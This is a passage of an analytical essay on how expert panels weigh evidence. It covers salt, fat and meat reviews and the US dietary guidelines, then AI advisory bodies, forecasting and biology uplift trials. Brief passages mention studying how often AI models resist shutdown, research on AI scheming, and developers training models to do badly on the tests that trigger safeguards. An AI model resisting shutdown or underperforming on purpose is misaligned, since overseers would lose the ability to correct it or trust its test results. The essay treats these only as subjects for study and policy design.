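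Trinquart and colleagues then tested whether authors favoured work they agreed with. They found that a report was "1.51 times more likely" to cite another with the same conclusion than one with a different conclusion. The figure is an odds ratio, so the difference in probability is somewhat smaller. If a report has a 15% chance of citing a paper with a different conclusion, an odds ratio of 1.51 gives it a 21% chance of citing an otherwise similar paper with the same conclusion. This bias is far milder than the one Greenberg found in research on beta amyloid. But researchers on the two sides rarely wrote papers together, so a newcomer would probably learn the field's history from one side.

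Systematic reviews are supposed to cover all the relevant studies, but ten reviews on salt often included different ones. They used 48 original studies between them. If one review included a given study, the chance that another did too was only 27%, and for randomised trials it was 15%. Some of the disagreement arose because reviews can't include studies that don't yet exist, and because some reviews looked at different patients or outcomes. Trinquart and colleagues thought these reasons didn't fully explain it. Reviews with a supportive conclusion included 43.7% of the supportive studies, while the other reviews included 23.0% of them. Reviews with a contradictory conclusion included 41.5% of the contradictory studies, compared with 14.4% for the other reviews.

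Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, accepted that the two camps ignore each other but warned against inferring that the science is evenly balanced. He pointed out that people also argue loudly about climate change, even though the evidence strongly favours one side. He thought that cutting salt would probably do more good than harm. Neal disclosed that he chaired a branch of a group that campaigns for less salt.

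According to O'Donnell, Mente and Yusuf (2016), in *Accepting what we don't know will lead to progress*, researchers generally agree that people who eat a great deal of salt should cut down to a moderate amount, and disagree only about going much lower. A guideline could easily state those two points with different levels of confidence. The three researchers also wanted guideline committees to exclude anyone who had advocated a position. Applied strictly, that rule might exclude them too, since their own studies are part of the dispute.

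### Fixing the rules before the search

A *systematic review* finds and grades all relevant studies by rules fixed in advance. The reviewers first write a protocol that states which people, change in diet, comparison and outcomes they will examine, and which kinds of study will count. *Saturated fat and human health*, the protocol for a new review of trials on saturated fat, describes the next steps. A librarian helps the team search four databases. Two people independently choose the studies, copy out the results and assess each study for bias. The team then combines the results and rates how certain the answer is.

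A protocol makes it harder to drop a study because of its result. It works less well in an old field, where the reviewers already know what the famous trials found when they write the rules and can predict which ones the rules will exclude.

GRADE, a method that an international group began to develop in 2000, provides a common scale for the last step. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to eat, has traditionally started at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, contradict each other, are too small to give a precise answer or address a different question, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise the rating for observational evidence if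 the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

Under these rules, the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer could reach high certainty without any trials, because the link was very strong and heavier smokers had a higher risk. The six trials that Harcombe and colleagues reviewed would start at high certainty but probably drop to low or very low, because the numbers were small, most of the men were already ill and the diets differed from the official advice.

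In a separate step, a panel decides whether to make a strong or a weak recommendation. It considers the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, the costs, and what people value. Doctors may strongly recommend a poorly tested treatment to a patient who will otherwise die, and a panel may only weakly recommend a thoroughly tested drug whose benefits barely outweigh its side effects. In these terms, Hegsted's "why not?" was a strong recommendation based on evidence of limited certainty. If McGovern's staff had printed both ratings beside each goal, the three senators would have had the warning they wanted.

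Neal argued that a highly structured protocol, which sorts evidence by type of study, can prevent experts from combining several weaker kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion.

### Red meat and the starting grade

That drawback became the subject of a public argument in October 2019, when a panel called NutriRECS applied GRADE to the evidence on meat. Its reviewers found that people who ate less red and processed meat had slightly lower rates of heart disease, cancer and diabetes. Nearly all of this evidence was observational, so they rated its certainty as low or very low. They also found that people who eat meat are reluctant to give it up. Eleven of the panel's 14 members voted to suggest that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they did, which the panel labelled a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The other three preferred a weak recommendation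 to eat less.

Critics, including prominent nutrition researchers at Harvard, asked the journal not to publish the articles. Some attacked the panel's leader, Bradley Johnston, for not disclosing earlier research funded by a food industry group, though that research fell outside the three years the journal asked about. The critics' main scientific objection was to GRADE. Its developers designed it largely for medical treatments, which researchers can test in trials, but nobody can assign thousands of people to eat red meat for 30 years. A scale that starts observational studies at a "low" rating will therefore rate most dietary advice poorly, however many long studies agree.

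The two sides mostly looked at the same studies and the same small differences in risk. They disagreed about where such evidence should start on the scale and how much weight to give people's fondness for meat. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, using different rules, had classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. Both verdicts can be right, because the agency judged whether processed meat causes cancer at all, while the panel judged whether the likely benefit justified a change in diet.

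GRADE made it easier to see where the disagreement lay, though it did not end it. An official who reads only "low certainty" may conclude that the studies were careless or that meat is safe, when the rating largely follows from a rule about study design. GRADE's developers have since allowed observational studies to start at high certainty if reviewers use a detailed checklist for bias.

### Setting aside a committee's report

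American law requires the government to revise its dietary guidelines every five years (Nutrition Policy Institute, 2026). The guidelines must reflect the preponderance of current scientific knowledge, but the departments that issue them don't have to accept their advisers' recommendations. The guidelines determine what schools may serve, and the consumer group CSPI (2026) estimates that they shape programmes and standards reaching at least one in four Americans.

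For the latest edition of the dietary guidelines, a committee of 20 experts worked for two years and held seven public meetings, according to CSPI. A member writes in *I served on the expert committee that advised the government on new dietary guidelines* that the committee wrote a protocol for each question before assessing the studies and that the public could comment at each step. The Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024) submitted its report in December 2024, a few weeks before the administration changed.

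The new guidelines appeared on 7 January 2026 under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose commission on children's health had cited studies that did not exist. The departments based them mainly on a second report published the same day, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. In it, the health department (HHS) wrote that the committee had judged every question through a "health equity lens", considering race, culture and income when it should have considered only nutrition.

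HHS had a fair principle, that questions of access and cost should come after the evidence on what is healthy. But its examples were mostly recommendations it disagreed with, such as favouring beans over meat, and it did not show that the lens had made the committee misread a study. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* objects that evidence about public health has to account for people's circumstances.

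HHS published a table showing what the departments had done with each of the committee's 56 recommendations. They adopted 14 in full and 12 in part, and left out 30. CSPI is therefore right that they rejected more than half, but the rejected recommendations differ widely in importance. They include the advice to replace butter with vegetable oil, which could affect many people's heart health, and a proposal to look for a better name for "Other Vegetables". The table gives no reasons for any of the decisions.

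The second report has many features of a good review. HHS describes protocols written in advance, checks for bias, grades for the strength of evidence and two outside reviewers for each part. But the departments chose its authors after deciding that the first report was inadequate, and they gave the public no comparable chance to comment. Close Concerns' *The US Department of Agriculture publishes a new dietary guideline for 2025-2030* notes that the report discloses financial ties to the beef, pork and dairy industries. That disclosure, which readers of the 1967 sugar review did not get, does not remove the ties.

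The 10% limit for saturated fat, which McGovern's staff had recommended in 1977, survived all this. The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* points out that the departments kept it while featuring steak, butter and full-fat milk prominently in their new food pyramid. On a diet of 2,000 calories a day, the limit is about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21, leaving about 1 gram for all other food. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, lists this among the guidelines' inconsistencies, though she praises the advice to eat real food and limit ultra-processed products.

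A group of 210 researchers, doctors and dietitians objected to the guidelines' science and procedure in a letter to the two departments' secretaries. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine (PCRM) sued on 19 August 2026 to have the guidelines withdrawn. PCRM promotes plant-based diets and had petitioned a federal agency over the 2019 meat recommendations. It argues that a "Secret Panel" of food industry insiders illegally influenced the guidelines. In the complaint, which Nestle quotes, PCRM alleges that the departments bypassed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which a judge had applied to the energy department's climate group seven months earlier. If PCRM wins, the court could reject the guidelines because of how the departments chose the panel, without deciding whether the dietary advice is sound.

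## Advisory arrangements that reduce selective citation and early closure

The American departments that issue the dietary guidelines could leave out more than half of their advisers' recommendations without giving reasons. Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies to weigh the evidence on AI, and officials are no more obliged to consider the advice of most of them. These bodies' rules on membership, evidence and disagreement still affect what officials hear. Researchers have tested such rules in medicine, psychology and forecasting, but rarely on government panels.

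### Four bodies and the people who pick them

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the report's Office of the Chair. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists 29 countries that nominated members of an advisory panel, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the list. The panel gives only technical feedback, and a team of more than 30 writers decides what to do with it.

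The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regional groups and serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. They must be independent of AI developers, and their declarations of interests are public.

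Governor Gavin Newsom chose the leaders of California's 2025 group himself. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's first bill on advanced models, he asked Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li for a report. Li had publicly opposed the bill and co-founded an AI company, so Luther Terry's rule for the smoking committee would have excluded her. The review stage added some balance. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report with the three leaders, list Bengio, who had supported the bill, among the draft's reviewers.

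### What they admit and how they disagree

Writers for the International AI Safety Report may use unreviewed work. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that they judge a source by its originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. They also put an asterisk beside references that come from AI companies, which takes almost no effort and lets readers see at once which sources are from industry. The UN panel's reference list mixes journal articles with preprints, company announcements and newspaper stories. California's group defined evidence most broadly and included historical cases and simulations, because it considered the science of testing AI too immature to rely on experiments alone.

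These choices are reasonable, because a ban on preprints would exclude much of what is known about AI, but they leave a great deal to the writers' judgement. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that AI is the first technology to affect cognitive and creative work on a massive scale. One of the six sources it cites for this claim is Wei and colleagues' paper on emergent abilities. Greenberg would call this a dead end citation, because the paper measured how test scores change with the scale of a model and did not study work.

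Both international bodies report disputes among researchers, for example over how many jobs AI will replace, but they say less about disputes among their own members. The UN panel describes its report as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues attach a similar disclaimer. A reader can't tell how many members doubted a particular sentence.

Each member of the UN panel has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The panel names its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but lists its members by country, without their employers. Readers have to find out for themselves that Silvio Savarese has led AI research at Salesforce, or that Joëlle Barral has held a senior research post at Google DeepMind.

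The International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between, the second in November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must report every year and can publish briefs on single topics at any time. Its next annual report will go to a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Newsom asked California's group for a single report. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments, and included a section in the final version on the main criticisms and what it had changed.

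No government has to answer these reports. The EU's panel has more leverage because it can send the Commission a formal alert about a particular model. The Commission can then demand information from the developer, designate the model as posing systemic risk, or do nothing.

### A preliminary report and a confident launch

The UN panel wrote its first report in three months. It described METR's trend better than the White House economists had, writing that the length of "certain software tasks" had been doubling every four to seven months. Like them, however, it left out the 50% success rate. The panel listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether existing AI rules work. It described wider consultation with outside experts as a later step.

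At the launch on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The science is here," and told governments not to wait, according to UN News (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the realities in the report "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to a United Nations press release.

Guterres may be right that governments should act now, since the panel warns that clear evidence could arrive too late to be useful. That is a reason to act despite uncertainty, but Gill's words don't allow for any. The organisation that hosts the panel presented a preliminary assessment as settled evidence on the day it appeared. Careful drafting can't prevent this, but the panel's co-chairs could at least ask to approve the press release, as medical authors sometimes do.

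### Balanced membership and disclosure

The best evidence for balanced membership is historical, because nobody has assigned similar questions to balanced and unbalanced panels and compared the answers. Tobacco companies could hardly call Terry's committee biased after being free to reject any candidate for it, whereas the American energy department's five-author climate report led to a lawsuit. The drawback is clearer, since Terry's rule against people who had stated opinions publicly would exclude Bengio from a panel on AI. A panel can also be balanced by appointing people who openly disagree, as the National Research Council did when it reviewed the hockey stick graph.

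Disclosure of conflicts of interest is easier to arrange, but psychological tests of it have been discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they kept it secret, perhaps because they felt that the listener had been warned. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough, and their guesses were worse than without disclosure.

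The coin-jar experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone to deal with conflicts of interest. Its task was very different from advising on AI policy, and an adviser who writes for expert readers may behave better. Disclosure also helps outsiders who want to check a panel's work. But if an adviser has a serious conflict, it is safer to have someone else write the affected chapter.

### Search rules and defined words

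Writers who choose their own sources can leave out inconvenient ones without noticing. Fixing the selection rules in advance makes this harder, and the best measurements of what such rules do come from medical trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials on heart disease funded by one of the US National Institutes of Health. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome before they began, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but its size suggests that many earlier successes depended on choosing the outcome afterwards.

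A literature review has the same weakness, though the evidence that protocols improve reviews is thinner. Reviews of the evidence on salt that used formal methods still chose different studies. A review of all AI research that followed a protocol would take many months and be out of date when it was finished, but a panel could use a protocol for a few contested questions. For example, only a handful of controlled trials have tested whether chatbots help novices with biology, so a complete search would take days.

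The UN panel could have used such a search. In its list of evidence gaps, it writes that "studies show" AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but it cites no study in that passage. It does add that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. Zhang and colleagues' results on computer tasks partly support the claim about expertise. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial does not, since novices with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than those without. If the panel had been required to list every trial, it would have had to make a narrower claim.

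Defined terms for confidence address a different failure, in which readers misjudge how sure the writers are. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms on people in 24 countries. The participants took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be. Their answers improved when the number appeared beside the word, and adding the numbers takes almost no effort. The study doesn't show that a minister will keep the word when quoting the sentence, or that the writers' own probabilities are accurate.

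The UN panel's executive summary shows the problem with leaving words like "may" undefined. The panel writes that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for some researchers who screen papers. It uses the same word for a forecast of catastrophe and an estimate of time saved, so readers have to guess how confident the panel is in each.

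### Three questions for a claim about a test

Officials often have no panel to help them assess a claim about AI. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues use as their main example GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They accept a high score as evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but not as evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, which would require also testing the model on other sciences, open-ended answers and problems outside science.

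The UN panel fails this check because it calls GPQA Diamond, a version of the set, "a PhD-level scientific reasoning test" when it reports that the best models now get around 95% right. Bengio and colleagues pass because they write that leading systems can answer such questions as well as experts do. The panel's claim could still be true despite the mismatch. Its next sentence gives better evidence of mathematical reasoning, reporting that the best score on FrontierMath, a much harder test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

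An aide could have asked the same questions about Senator Budd's press release on chatbots and viruses, or about testimony that cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition. Salaudeen and colleagues don't report whether officials who use the questions make fewer mistakes. But the questions take minutes and require no statistics, so an office loses little by trying them. The questions won't reveal invented data or a missing study, because they cover one claim and one test at a time.

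Salaudeen and colleagues would also have the developer of an AI system state which claims its tests support, and why, before anyone uses the system in a critical area such as healthcare. That would shift the work to the people who know the tests best, but they also have the most to gain from a generous answer.

### Dissent inside the panel

A panel that reports only what everyone accepts may close a question too soon. Experimental evidence indicates that disagreement improves a group's work before it reaches a decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose among job candidates and divided the relevant facts among the members, so that no one could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that agreed at the start, even when no member had first favoured that candidate.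 This was apparently because people who disagreed discussed more of the facts.

That supports appointing people who disagree. It gives weaker support for publishing their disagreement afterwards, which may mainly help advocates, such as the industry scientists on Canada's cigarette panels. A panel can reduce this risk by publishing a dissent only if the dissenters identify the sentence they reject and the evidence against it, and by stating how many members share their view. For the UN panel, "four of 40 members think the evidence does not support this" would be far more useful than a general disclaimer.

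### Studies that opponents run together

Opponents can also agree on a study before anyone knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration, and took part in one about money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. Each side had been partly right, so citing either original paper alone would have misled an official.

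Joint work on AI risk has gone less well. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, had 11 people who were worried about advanced AI debate 11 sceptics for weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that by the end the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. They identified some events before 2030 that would change their minds, though none would have closed most of the gap.

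Kahneman and Killingsworth had data that could show which of them was right. The two groups arguing about AI had no such data, only each other's arguments about a date most of them won't live to see. Joint studies therefore suit narrower questions, such as how often models resist shutdown in a realistic setting. The UK researchers who compared research on AI scheming to ape language studies could design such a test with Anthropic's staff, and both groups could state beforehand what each result would mean. They would need time, money and a referee both sides trusted.

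### Predictions written down before the result

The same institute tried a cheaper method on Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results were in, all 77 predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

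The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this ranking could be partly due to chance. But nobody in the survey can now claim to have expected the result all along, and a government that had consulted only virologists would have received the least accurate forecast.

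Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower.

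These data show whether people converge, which most of the other arrangements can't show, but they don't show what caused the change. The forecasters saw the results and their colleagues' forecasts at the same time, so some may have moved towards the group regardless of the results. A third set of people who saw the forecasts but not the results would have separated the two effects. The 12 who dropped out may also have held different views.

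Agreement among forecasters can also make a result seem more certain than it is. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and the same number of people, the middle half of the forecasts of the AI group's success rate fell between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in that group, the only result in that range is exactly five successes, which would occur only about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 6.5%. The range describes how closely the forecasters' best guesses agree, but an official could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the result.

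The conditional forecasts may be the most useful part for policy. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how they would estimate outbreak risk if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original. Respondents had said which result would worry them, and roughly how much, before they had any reason to defend or attack the trial.

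### Trials that take longer than a model release

Forecasts need to be checked against results, and some of those results have to come from people other than the developers. NIST provided such results for face recognition. Outside tests may also change how developers behave, since the companies named in the first *Gender Shades* audit did better in the second.

For AI and biology, the difficulty is time. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial explains in a post for METR that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took a team of four more than a year, including the time to design the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. Four leading models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best available.

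Quick question-and-answer tests fit the release schedule, and for years they could rule out danger because models did worse than experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialties. Such a high score can't establish whether a novice could do the work, as the trial then demonstrated.

The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of each new model. A trial would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. The first trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as some written biology tests, which cost between $0.4 million and $2.9 million to make. Models often beat those written tests within months. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The main shortage is of people who can organise such a study.

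This schedule depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a trial reveals a danger six months after release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards, but not once it has published the weights. The researcher acknowledges this limit, and also that a trial may understate what a model can do, because 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to get help with a failed experiment. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be even harder.

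### Revision, and the features compared

Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2007) measured how quickly medical reviews go out of date by following 100 systematic reviews and looking for new evidence that would change their conclusions. Such evidence appeared within two years for 23 of the reviews, and for seven it already existed on the day of publication. AI research moves faster than medical research. Hong and colleagues published the trial in the same month as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose writers had stopped collecting evidence in December. Bengio had to add a note about o3 to the first edition because OpenAI announced the model's test scores after the writers had finished.

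The two interim updates were a sensible response. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered only technical safeguards and risk management, which a small team can revise quickly. No one has measured whether officials notice such updates. Revisions also need to reach the documents that cited the old version. After MIT disowned the materials paper, documents citing it often weren't corrected.

| Feature | Failure it targets | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
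| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced membership | One-sided selection of studies | Historical cases | Can exclude leading experts |
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden motives | Made advice worse in one experiment | False reassurance |
| Search rules fixed in advance | Selective citation | Far fewer positive heart trials after registration | Months of work for broad topics |
| Defined confidence terms | Misread certainty | Readers closer to the intended meaning | Can suggest false precision |
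| Published dissent | Premature closure | Indirect, from experiments on group discussion | A platform for weak objections |
| Joint studies by opponents | Each side citing its own work | One dispute resolved, one stalemate | Slow, and needs willing opponents |
| Recorded forecasts | Hindsight and shifting standards | Views converged, cause unclear | Small, but agreement can mislead |
| Independent tests | Reliance on developers' claims | Error rates fell after a public audit | About $1.9 million for one trial |
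| Scheduled revision | Outdated findings | Reviews are known to age, benefit unmeasured | Permanent staff |

An office with little money could start with defined confidence terms, recorded forecasts and the Stanford questions, because all three are cheap and easy to drop if they don't help. Independent tests are the most effective way to settle a dispute, but only where someone can build a test that both sides accept.

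### Should a conference lead?

Many groups produce evidence on AI, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but Bommasani thinks no one has a process for bringing researchers to agreement on disputed points. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that the field's largest conference take this on. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani argues that no other venue has as much standing with both scientists and governments.

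The proposed experiments are inexpensive. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with two topics. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers haven't agreed which methods qualify. They also disagree about compute thresholds, which a working group could compare with alternatives such as a company's size or a model's test results.

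Surveys of researchers are the most promising part of these advisory arrangements. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked language technology researchers for their own views and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. The guesses were often wrong. For example, respondents greatly overestimated how many others believed that larger models would solve the field's practical problems. An official who relies on one researcher's impression of what "most experts think" may therefore be badly misinformed, and a survey would correct that without requiring anyone to agree.

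Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that policy is none of NeurIPS's business. Bommasani replies that the conference already publishes work on policy and has often widened its scope. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

The conference's dependence on industry is a harder problem. AI companies fund much of NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani concedes this and suggests rules like those for conflicts of interest in peer review, but those rules deal with individual reviewers, while a consensus would involve the whole field. The conference also has few virologists or lawyers, so its attendees are better placed to judge a test of coding ability than a claim about pandemics.

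Bommasani also argues that parallel consensus efforts could do harm by splitting the field. The risk of relying on a single process seems at least as serious, because no other group would be in a position to notice its mistakes. Officials also have better reason to believe an answer that two groups reached separately.

### Slow, captured or closed too early

Critics of expert panels can cite examples from all of this. Panels are slow relative to AI progress. If METR's latest estimate of the trend holds, the length of software tasks AI can complete will grow nearly sevenfold between the UN panel's first report and its next annual one.

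Panels are also open to capture, and not only by companies. Governments nominate advisers and pay for secretariats, and Newsom picked his experts just after vetoing the bill that created the need for them. Capture by a small circle of researchers is easier to overlook. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed California's draft. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise the international report and sit on the UN panel. Bommasani was a lead writer for California and helped write the international report. All of them may be excellent choices, but an official who finds the same claim in three reports does not have three independent opinions. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly and lists the 2026 edition twice in its references, under different numbers.

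A panel can also close a question itself. Once 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly have reported, a researcher who disagrees has to argue against the UN as well as the evidence. That is useful if the panel is right, but a mistake by the panel will last longer than one in a single paper. Oppenheimer's complaint about sea level applies here because AI researchers disagree most about the extreme risks, and panels seeking agreement tend to give little space to those.

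These objections are reasons not to give any one panel final authority. They are weaker arguments against having panels at all, because the alternative is usually a hearing where each side brings its own studies.

### Rules that name the evidence they are waiting for

A law could require safeguards if a model reaches a specified result on a test run by someone other than its developer. This would let legislators avoid both acting on weak evidence and waiting indefinitely. Several AI companies have made similar "if-then" commitments about their own models.

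Suppose a legislature orders a repeat of the biology trial every six months, with 77 people in each group. It requires stronger safeguards if the success rate of the group with AI models is at least 15 percentage points higher than the other group's, an effect the researcher in the METR post gives as an example. If the true success rates were 5% and 20%, the trial would reach this trigger only about half the time, because chance would often make the gap look smaller. A ten-point trigger would be reached more than 80% of the time. If the models made no difference and 6% of each group succeeded, the ten-point trigger would produce a false alarm in about one trial in 200. The legislature can therefore decide whether it would rather risk missing a real effect or raising a false alarm before any company knows whether its model is affected.

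Such a rule has weaknesses. A trial of novices provides little evidence about experts, so the rule could reassure people about the wrong danger. Developers might train models to do badly on the chosen tasks. Safeguards also take months to build, and the METR post advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

Someone also has to produce the evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani suggests giving companies incentives to have outsiders test their models before release, with published results that state how much time and access the testers had. But a company that would have to adopt new safeguards after a bad result has reason to hope that nobody runs the tests. The law should therefore specify who pays for them, give the testers access to the models, and set a date after which the safeguards apply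 even if there is no result.
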